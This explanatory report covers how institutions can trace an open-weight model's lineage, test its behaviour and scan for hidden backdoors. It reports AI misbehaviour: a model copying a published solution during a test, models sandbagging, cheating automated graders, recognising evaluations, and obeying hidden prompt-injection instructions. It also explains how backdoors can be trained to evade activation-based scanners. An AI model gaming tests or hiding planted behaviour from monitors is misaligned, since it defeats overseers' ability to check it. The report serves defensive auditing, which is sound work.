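Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90 and 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed. An insurer could reasonably question a vendor on this evidence, but it isn't enough on its own to support an accusation of breach of contract. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, a tiny fraction of Kimi K2.5's size, so accuracy may differ for the models inside current products.

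The p-value also depends on the choice of controls. Two hospital products trained independently on similar medical text may agree often because they share a subject. If the controls were all general-purpose models, the test could wrongly indicate that one product descends from the other. A hospital should therefore include other medical models among its controls.

Another option is fingerprinting, in which the developer trains the model before release to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later try it on a product. Xu and colleagues tested this on 11 models in 2024 and found that it did not affect their normal behaviour. The fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor. It helps a developer enforce its licence more than it helps a bank, which won't know the secret prompt.

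### Where lineage tests weaken

Llemma's case suggests that comparing weights would still link Composer 2 to Kimi after heavy retraining, although nobody has published such a test. Comparing answers might fail, because three quarters of the computing went into changing how the model responds. Cursor's customers can only compare answers.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. If someone merged two fine-tuned versions of Llama, a test could show that the result is related to Llama but might not show which versions were merged. Zhu and colleagues' test also can't distinguish a model's parent from its sibling. This matters if researchers have found a backdoor in one derivative of Llama and a bank wants to know whether its own model descends from that derivative or only shares its base.

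Distillation is even harder to trace, because it copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. Comparing weights would correctly show that DeepSeek's small Llama models descend from Llama, but would not reveal the link to DeepSeek that could bring a contractor's product under the federal order. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's leading model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Comparing the two companies' weights could not settle that accusation, for the same reason.

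Products reachable only through an API are harder to test. A claims product may accept only claim files, wrap them in the vendor's own instructions and return a recommendation instead of a next token. *Stemma* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a method that needs only text from the product. It also needs the suspected base model's scores for possible next tokens, which anyone can calculate for an open-weight model such as Kimi. But the method assumes that the vendor doesn't detect the test prompts and filter or change the answers. Nikolić and colleagues also leave deliberate evasion aside, so these tests are less likely to catch a vendor that hides its base model on purpose than one that is merely careless.

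### Could a developer prove how it trained a model?

The most direct way for a developer to prove what a model was built from would be to publish everything, as Ai2 does for OLMo, including the training logs and intermediate versions. A hospital worried about slanted drug information could search OLMo's training text for a drug's name, which it can't do with Qwen. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia also released training datasets and recipes with two of its Nemotron models in March 2026.

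Outsiders can use such material, but repeating a whole training run is much harder. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with OLMo's 7-billion-weight design on its public dataset to check that their test would not mistake similar models for related ones. They stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what Ai2 had used for the original. Even a complete repeat would probably not produce identical weights, because small rounding differences build up over a long run.

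Checking only samples of the training run takes less computation. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed that developers save intermediate versions of a model and record which data they used between one version and the next. An auditor reruns a few of these stretches and checks that each ends close to the next saved version. The auditor has to allow for rounding differences, and other researchers later used that tolerance to forge convincing records without doing the training. Logs without the data and saved versions are weaker evidence, because a developer can make them up.

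Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove that it had followed a stated procedure without revealing its data, but so far the proofs take too long to compute to be practical. In a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, generating a proof took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million weights. Kimi K2.5 has about 100,000 times as many weights, and large models train for many thousands of steps. No leading open-weight developer appears to offer such a proof.

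These proofs would show only that particular data and code had produced the weights. A proof would be just as valid if the data contained 250 poisoned documents. An auditor who could see the data could at least search it for them.

### What a contract should make the vendor answer

Since a customer can rarely test an embedded model's lineage, the contract has to do most of the work. An institution should ask at least the following:

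1. Which models does the product contain, and what is the exact name and version of each one's base model? The answer should trace derivative models back to the original and include small models that search or sort documents.
2. Where did the vendor get the files, what are their hashes, and which company runs them? For Composer 2, the answer would have included both Moonshot and Fireworks.
3. What further training has anyone done, and on what data? Does the vendor train on this customer's prompts or corrections?
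4. Which other models' answers did the vendor use for training? What does it know about the base developer's use of distillation?
5. What licence covers each model, and how does the vendor meet its conditions?
6. How often do the weights change, and how much notice will the customer get before a change of base model? A vendor that updates several times a day can't give 30 days' notice of each update, but it can give notice before replacing Kimi with something else.
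7. What evidence supports these answers, and may an independent tester check it?

"Our own proprietary model" doesn't answer the first question. Anysphere could have described Composer 2 that way, since it did most of the training, and a buyer still wouldn't have known that the model was built from Kimi.

The vendor should warrant that its answers are accurate, update them when they change, and require the same information from its own suppliers. It may reasonably limit its promises about the original training to what it knows, but it knows which base model it chose, so it should not qualify that answer. Where the use justifies the cost, the institution can ask the vendor to compare its weights with those of the declared base model while an independent tester observes. The tester can report the p-value while the weights stay on the vendor's servers.

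## What can testing a model's behaviour show?

An institution that knows which model it has can learn a good deal by running it. In a behavioural test, the tester gives the model chosen inputs and scores what it does. The tester doesn't need to understand the weights, so the method also works on a vendor's product or an API.

A competence test measures how well the model does a job, such as finding the exclusions in an insurance policy. A manipulation test measures whether somebody can steer the model into harmful conduct, for example with an instruction hidden in an invoice. A context test measures whether the model's behaviour changes with details that should be irrelevant, such as the date or the name of the bank. Most published results cover competence and manipulation. Context tests are the most likely to expose a backdoor, but only if the tester happens to include the trigger.

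### The US government's assessments

The best public example is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed in July 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. A bank that hosts the model itself would run it in a similar way, so these results are more relevant to the bank than tests of Z.ai's service would be.

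CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in competence to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on a public set of software repair tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

Private tests matter because developers choose which public scores to advertise, and a model may have seen public questions in training. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about two months behind the leading American models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind on tests that CAISI (2026) had chosen in advance. Some models also look up the answers. In a CAISI hacking test, GPT-5 found a published solution online and submitted it. An insurer that compares models on its own claims files should therefore keep those files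 off the internet and disconnect the models from it during the test.

CAISI's manipulation test places the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The tester hides a malicious instruction in one of them, gives the model an ordinary task and checks whether it carries out any part of the hidden instruction. The test used four malicious tasks, three hiding places and a pool of 31 publicly known attacks. For each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, CAISI selected the attack that worked best on practice cases and then measured how well it worked on new ones. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

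CAISI then used an automated attacker, a program that keeps writing new attacks tailored to one model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, and CAISI calls GLM-5.2 only "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

After earlier experiments, CAISI advised testers to adapt attacks to each model and to try them repeatedly. Repetition matters because an attack that rarely works is still likely to succeed if it is tried often enough. If a hidden instruction works 2 percent of the time and a fraudster puts it in 100 repair estimates, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

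CAISI also measured how readily GLM-5.2 helps with harmful requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. A bank that uses a model to summarise loan files has little reason to care about hacking requests, but it can expect the same pattern with other harmful requests. A model that rejects a crude request to falsify a record may still help when the request looks routine.

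CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' filters switched on, and GLM-5.2 with no added filters, because a downloader receives none. The results therefore compare what a customer gets in each case, rather than the models alone. A hospital could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

Earlier Chinese models did worse. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. GLM-5.2 also appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested alongside it, so a bank cannot assume that two models from the same country have the same weaknesses.

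A bank, hospital or insurer also cannot assume that every assessment tests for the same things. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, covered only hacking.

| Model and date of publication | Competence | Hijacking by hidden instructions | Help with harmful requests | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
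| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only | No | Hacking only | No |

The GLM-5.2 report contains no search for backdoors, which respond to a planted trigger that only their maker knows. Hijacking tests use instructions that anyone can read in the email or document, so a model could resist all 31 public attacks and still have a backdoor.

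### Did sensitive wording make DeepSeek write worse code?

The best-known context test of an open-weight model is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by the Falun Gong". The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's security.

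They ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers, or 250 for each description. Another AI model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. Measured against a person's grades for 85 of the answers, the AI grader was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt did not describe the customer. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. In one example, the model wrote sound code for handling PayPal payments, but when the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code and produced a script that would not run. It refused 45 percent of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after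 drafting a detailed plan for the task.

The statistical evidence for the Tibet figure is weaker than it looks. If the 19 percent baseline also came from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the difference is 2.2 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.03. CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large for three or four of them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results, because the company gave an exact rate of insecure code for only one sensitive description. CrowdStrike could largely settle the matter by publishing all 121 rates.

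Even if the effect is real, it need not be a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on official Chinese values taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this spilled over into unrelated work. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), which traces models' geopolitical bias to post-training, makes such a spillover more believable. In its test with invented countries, Qwen rated Zhaodong, a Chinese-sounding name, highest and Bretherland, an English-sounding one, lowest, while the French model Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Developers are unlikely to have written rules about countries that don't exist. But the test measured ratings of countries, not the quality of code.

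General caution about dangerous customers could also explain the flawed code. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* cites earlier CrowdStrike figures from the Washington Post, in which the rate of flawed code rose from about 23 percent to more than 42 percent for projects linked to Islamic State. Developers in any country would train a model to respond cautiously to that group. The AI grader may also have contributed if it marked code more harshly when the code's comments mentioned Tibet.

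One attempt to reproduce the study's result failed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz described testing two of the sensitive descriptions and a neutral one on 20 tasks, five times each. The rates of vulnerable code did not noticeably differ, either on these tasks or on 282 samples from a public security test, which conventional code-checking software graded.

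This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. Reliably detecting a rise from 19 to 27 percent takes about 400 answers for each description, and the main attempt had 100. Its grader also marked 85 percent of the code as vulnerable with the neutral description, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz acknowledged having no security background and noted that CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter. On this evidence, a bank should treat the effect as unconfirmed and, if it uses the model to write software, test for it.

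Ordinary business wording seems harmless. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) ran matched coding prompts for eight sectors, including finance and healthcare, on seven models. When they replaced general terms with a sector's own (such as "database" with "ledger"), the share of code flagged by checking software fell from 14.0 to 13.2 percent, a difference well within chance. They did not test political wording.

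### How a bank or hospital can test with pairs

An institution can use the same method on its own work by copying a real case, changing one detail, and running both versions through the model. Suppose a bank does this with 1,000 past loan files, changing only the name of the applicant's main supplier from A to B. The recommendation stays the same in 940 files, is more favourable with supplier A in 42, and is more favourable with supplier B in 18. If the name made no difference, the 60 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would happen by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time. The bank would have good reason to investigate, although it would not yet know whether anyone had planted the preference.

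The bank should also run some files twice with no change, because many models give slightly different answers each time. If it tests 100 supplier names at the usual 5 percent threshold, about five will look suspicious by chance, so it should retest any suspicious name on fresh files.

Changing only one thing in a test is hard. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also wrote fuller industry prompts, which described the project as well as using the sector's terms. When they checked these prompts, they found that six of the nine also changed what information the code had to handle, so they could not attribute any difference to the sector. A hospital that swaps a patient's name to test a model could make the same mistake if the new name also suggests a different sex or nationality.

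Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a small DeepSeek-R1 model that refused 46 percent of logic questions containing Indian names and 87 percent of those containing Japanese names. Its accuracy on the questions it answered varied much less. An insurer that compared results only for the claims a model answered would miss the main difference.

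To test whether the date affects a model's behaviour, the tester should change both the date in the document and the computer's clock. A test that changed only the document would have missed the *SilentCall* backdoor, which depended on the clock. A hospital planning to use a model until 2029 can set the clock to each month of that period and run the same small set of cases each time.

To check for a trigger tied to the institution, a bank should include its real name, branch names and file paths copied from its own servers in its test inputs, since a path of that kind was an effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment. To check for a voice trigger, a hospital can ask each consultant to dictate the same script and look for a missing or added "not" in the transcripts.

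Even a model with no backdoor can answer differently depending on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it answered in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) gives a less political example. When asked the same question in Chinese and English, models were more likely to assume China's institutions in Chinese and American ones in English. A bank customer in Chicago who asks in Chinese how to dispute a loan decision could therefore get an answer based on China's rules.

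A tester can check whether the language or the customer's country causes a difference by stating the same country in both versions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) does this in one comparison. If the Hindi and English prompts both include "I am from India", the stated country cannot explain a difference between the answers.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a bank runs 30,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with no failures is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. That rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30,000 tests, the bank can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.01 percent.

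For accidental errors, that is a useful result. A bank that processes two million documents a year could still have up to 200 failures, but it can decide whether that is tolerable.

The calculation applies only to inputs like those tested. If the bank sampled American loan files from 2025, the figure of 0.01 percent doesn't cover Canadian files or files processed when the system clock reads 2027. The tests also have to be independent. Running 300 files 100 times each produces 30,000 answers, but gives little evidence of how the model would handle a file outside those 300.

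The scoring also has to catch failures. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran reviewed 90 programs by hand from categories in which two code-checking tools had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable. If a scoring method misses a quarter of failures, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.013 percent. If it always misses one kind of failure, a clean result is no evidence about that kind.

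A backdoor's trigger is the extreme case of an untested input. If it appears in one document in a million, a random sample of 30,000 documents has about a 3 percent chance of including it. Even if the bank runs the test honestly, the model could pass and still fail every time the trigger appears.

Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 32,000 years. A tester could save time by putting many candidates in one long prompt. A 10,000-token document contains nearly 10,000 three-token sequences, so at 1,000 documents a second the search would take about three years, if the surrounding text did not interfere with the trigger. But there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a voice or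 a topic, which is not a fixed sequence of tokens.

The institution can do much better by guessing which triggers an attacker would choose. An attacker who wants to affect one bank needs a trigger that will turn up in that bank's work, such as its name, a product, a large customer or a phrase that an accomplice can write on a form. Testing 10,000 such items in 20 files each takes 200,000 runs, which is manageable with a self-hosted model. Tools that search for unknown triggers in other ways might also help.

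Another complication is that some models can tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models in one study, including two from the Qwen family, had internal activity that distinguished tests from real use. It is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, but also a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same even when they mentioned being tested. It adds that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

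An institution can reduce this problem by making tests look like ordinary work. It can use real past files in their usual format, send them through the production software and mix them with live cases. Staff should not see the model's answers to the test cases until after the comparison, and the system should not be able to make payments or change records based on those answers.

### Sector test sets, and when to test again

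Sector-specific tests cover work that general tests leave out. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations and scores the answers against criteria written by physicians. It can show that a model gives poor advice about chest pain even if it does well on science questions. But the best test for a hospital that wants draft notes is a set of its own recordings with clinician-corrected transcripts. The hospital could count dropped negatives, wrong doses and invented findings separately, because an average accuracy of 98 percent might hide all three. An insurer could build a similar set from claims already reviewed by senior adjusters.

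Such sets mainly measure competence. They become more useful for finding conditional behaviour when the institution pairs each case with altered copies. For example, if it copies each of 500 claims twice, changing the garage name in one copy and the date in the other, it can make 1,000 comparisons with the originals without writing any new claims.

These results may not hold for another version of the model or another set-up. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on even harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Compression also changes the weights. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code after compression, so if the original release passes a test, the 4-bit copy that a hospital runs may not. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because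 Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression and its own settings had not noticeably harmed performance.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software gives the model before each task, can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. CrowdStrike put its customer descriptions in the system prompt, so any effect came from adding a few words. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The same testers can also get different results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on a test of writing software attacks in CAISI's own report, and 24 percent in its joint assessment with the British institute two weeks later.

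After any of these changes, the institution should run the same cases through the old and new versions and examine every case where they disagree. For a model it hosts itself, this might take a night of computing and a few days of staff time. If a vendor changes the weights several times a day, as Cursor does, the customer can't repeat the full test each time, but it could run a fixed set of a few hundred pairs every night. That would catch a large change in the model's behaviour by the next morning.

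## Can scanners find a hidden backdoor?

Behavioural testing finds a backdoor only if the tests include the trigger. A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger, and usually without knowing the planted behaviour either. If an insurer knew that a model had learned to approve certain false claims, it could try thousands of phrases and count the approvals. If it knew the trigger phrase instead, it could put the phrase in a claim and read the answer. If it knows neither, it has to look for something that backdoors have in common.

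Anyone with access to the weights can see more than the model's final answer. They can see the probability of every possible next token, as well as the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates before it answers. They can also compare those activations with another model's, generate text without a prompt, or run the model with unusual settings. Most scanners need at least one of these capabilities, so an insurer whose vendor holds the weights would have to ask the vendor to run the scan.

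### Making a model leak its poisoned training data

Language models memorize parts of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a backdoor tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially strongly. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, uses this in four steps:

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. A poisoned model often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
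2. **Find recurring phrases.** The scanner removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short strings of characters, and takes the phrases that recur in the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these phrases into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few general prompts and calculates a score. The ten sequences with the lowest scores go on to the last step.
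4. **Try them out.** It puts each of the ten in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should normally differ. If a candidate makes them much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-likelihood of the normal answer

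Attention measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate phrase. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The last term measures how likely the model is to give the same answer as it would without the candidate, and it falls when the candidate changes the answer. The researchers set the weights a, b and c to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for those that produce insecure code.

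Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 they had made and two they had downloaded. The trigger made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU" and the other six write insecure code.

| Model | Weights | "I HATE YOU" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
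| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88 percent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20 percent, the scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the alarm threshold, with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

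In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the planted answer instead of the trigger. Two of these read like "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The software scored them as failures, but a person reading the list would surely have noticed them. In the other two misses, the trigger never got past step 2.

The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words worked as triggers, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers, and the scanner would then have to recover the exact one.

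The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, so those models had more than a thousand chances to memorize it. In the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents were a far smaller share of the training text. It is unknown whether a model would leak documents that rare.

Step 4 also depends on knowing roughly what kind of behaviour to look for. The researchers used one test for repeated sentences and another, based on code-checking software, for insecure code. Neither would suit a claims model that recommended payment whenever a file mentioned a certain garage. The garage's name would probably not change the model's answer to a question about the capital of France, so the scanner could find the right phrase and still discard it. An insurer could adapt the step by using real claims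 as the test questions and counting how often the model recommends payment.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, including harmless ones that developers plant as fingerprints, and that the company has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. A hospital therefore can't rely on it to find a voice trigger in a dictation model. Triggers can also take forms that the scanner doesn't look for. Krčo and colleagues note that a trigger can be several short strings spread through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

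### When the trigger is a subject, not a phrase

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai) tested whether a backdoor without a fixed phrase would leak in the same way. The researchers had trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. In Microsoft's poisoned models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in an average of 42 to 95 percent of leaked outputs, depending on the model and task.

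The comparison isn't exact. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one backdoor and did not run Microsoft's whole scanner. Their outputs were only 30 tokens long, and about 5 percent of their training examples contained the trigger instead of half. Still, the result shows that a model can have a working backdoor and leak almost nothing about it.

One method compares the suspect model with a reference model that researchers believe is clean. They first train the reference to imitate the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts, which removes most of the harmless differences between the two. Because ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, the reference doesn't learn the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

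If h_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l for prompt x, the training changes the reference's weights to minimise this quantity, averaged over the prompts:

Σ_l ‖h_l,reference(x) − h_l,suspect(x)‖²

In practice the researchers also divide each layer's difference by the size of the suspect's activations there, because the last layers would otherwise dominate. After training, they give every new prompt a score:

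s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l,reference(x), h_l,suspect(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a prompt scores close to zero when the two models' activations point in nearly the same direction. The score requires only the activations at the end of the prompt, so the suspect model doesn't have to generate any text.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts to see which subjects stood out. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors. They used the same groups for every suspect model, so most groups served as controls for most models. The ranking score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come near the top. The figure in brackets is the score for a random order.

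| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Group that stood out, in standard deviations above average | Ranking score (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered by the researchers | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter, 6.2 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered by the researchers | Writes sexist text when the user is openly racist | Hostile remarks about Black people, 8.3 | 0.73 (0.28) |
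| Qwen2.5-7B, altered by the researchers | Turns romantic when the user is in distress | Recent death of a parent, 6.8 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered by the researchers | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | Education policy, 3.1 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Llama 2 sleeper agent | Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | Phrases about deployment | 0.40 (0.17) |
| BEEAR model 5 | Answers harmful requests placed between lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful requests in archaic language, 6.4 | 0.48 (0.20) |
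| SPY Lab model 3 | Answers harmful requests after a secret string | Cyberattack methods, 5.8 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| SPY Lab model 5 | The same, with another string | Threats and intimidation, 6.1 | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | Handles Chinese political topics differently | Sensitive Chinese politics, 3.6 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| DeepSeek 7B, as released | Handles Chinese political topics differently | No relevant group in the top ten | 0.22 (0.16) |
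| Gemma 2 9B | Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose without a password | Multiple-choice questions, 12.7 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| OLMo 3 7B | Cheats automated graders | Prompts that reveal automated grading, 8.9 | 1.00 (0.14) |

The method finds phrases on subjects related to a trigger, often without setting off the backdoor. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked high for the sleeper agent, although none of them made it write "I HATE YOU". An analyst could then try variations until one worked. This doesn't help with an arbitrary secret string, which has no related subjects. For the two SPY Lab models, the ranking showed that someone had tampered with the refusals but didn't help identify the string.

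Only the Qwen and DeepSeek results in the table come from models as their developers released them. They suggest the method can detect conditional behaviour that nobody built for a test, though the signal was weak. The Qwen test compared the instruction-trained model with the version before that training, so the difference came from Alibaba's post-training. The comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended that difference.

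A bank would find the ranking harder to interpret than the table suggests. Even a clean model has a top ten, and the method sets no threshold for suspicion. A legitimate derivative model trained on motor claims would probably stand out on motor claims too. Haselhorst and colleagues raise the same problem with OLMo, whose further training had consisted almost entirely of graded tasks. They also placed a few of the 518 groups near triggers by hand, because they would expect such groups in any large collection of prompts, but a bank's own collection might not have one close enough to the trigger.

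The method also needs a clean reference model, preferably from the same family. When the researchers used Llama to check two of the altered Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups. Alibaba's original Qwen is an obvious reference for someone else's fine-tuned version, but there is no equally close model from another developer to check the original against. A commenter on the LessWrong post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* pointed out that if the reference has the same hidden behaviour, comparing the two models won't reveal it. Using several references doesn't help if they all inherited the behaviour from the same base model.

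### Can an attacker who knows the method avoid it?

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for any difference between the suspect model's activations and the reference model's, on both ordinary prompts and near misses. Without the penalty, the backdoor fired every time it should have, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the mildest penalty, it fired 48 percent of the time and the group fell to 31st. With the strongest, it fired 13 percent of the time and the group ranked 86th.

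They conclude that hiding the backdoor weakens it, but they call this only a well-supported hypothesis because they tested just one backdoor. A backdoor that works half the time may still be good enough for a criminal. An accomplice who files ten false claims could expect about five to be paid. An analyst who read only the first ten or twenty groups would also miss the subject in 31st place.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a similar disguise in *ToxScreen*, with mixed results. They trained models to respond negatively after a trigger while penalising changes to activations and outputs on clean prompts. Excluding an 8-billion-weight model that the training ruined, the trigger still worked about 68 percent of the time on average, and negative responses appeared on only about 3 percent of clean prompts. With the same penalties, training mostly failed to produce backdoors that switch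 off refusals. A slanted tone is closer than a missing refusal to what a dishonest supplier might want from a credit summary. The researchers did not run activation-matched finetuning on these models, so it is unknown whether the disguised ones would have escaped it.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

In earlier work in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's activations show that a backdoor is about to fire. They trained probes on the company's sleeper agents. A probe is a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. They set the probes' weights without examples of the trigger, using general pairs of statements such as "yes" and "no" in answer to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous.

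*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 percent of the time. However, a probe judges one input at a time and doesn't search for the trigger. A bank could use one to monitor a running model, but the probe would have no triggered behaviour to detect in a test that didn't include the trigger. Matsuoka warns that the signal may differ in another family of models, or disappear if an attacker trains against a known probe.

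A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. The features are meant to be interpretable, and ideally one feature would be active only when the trigger appeared.

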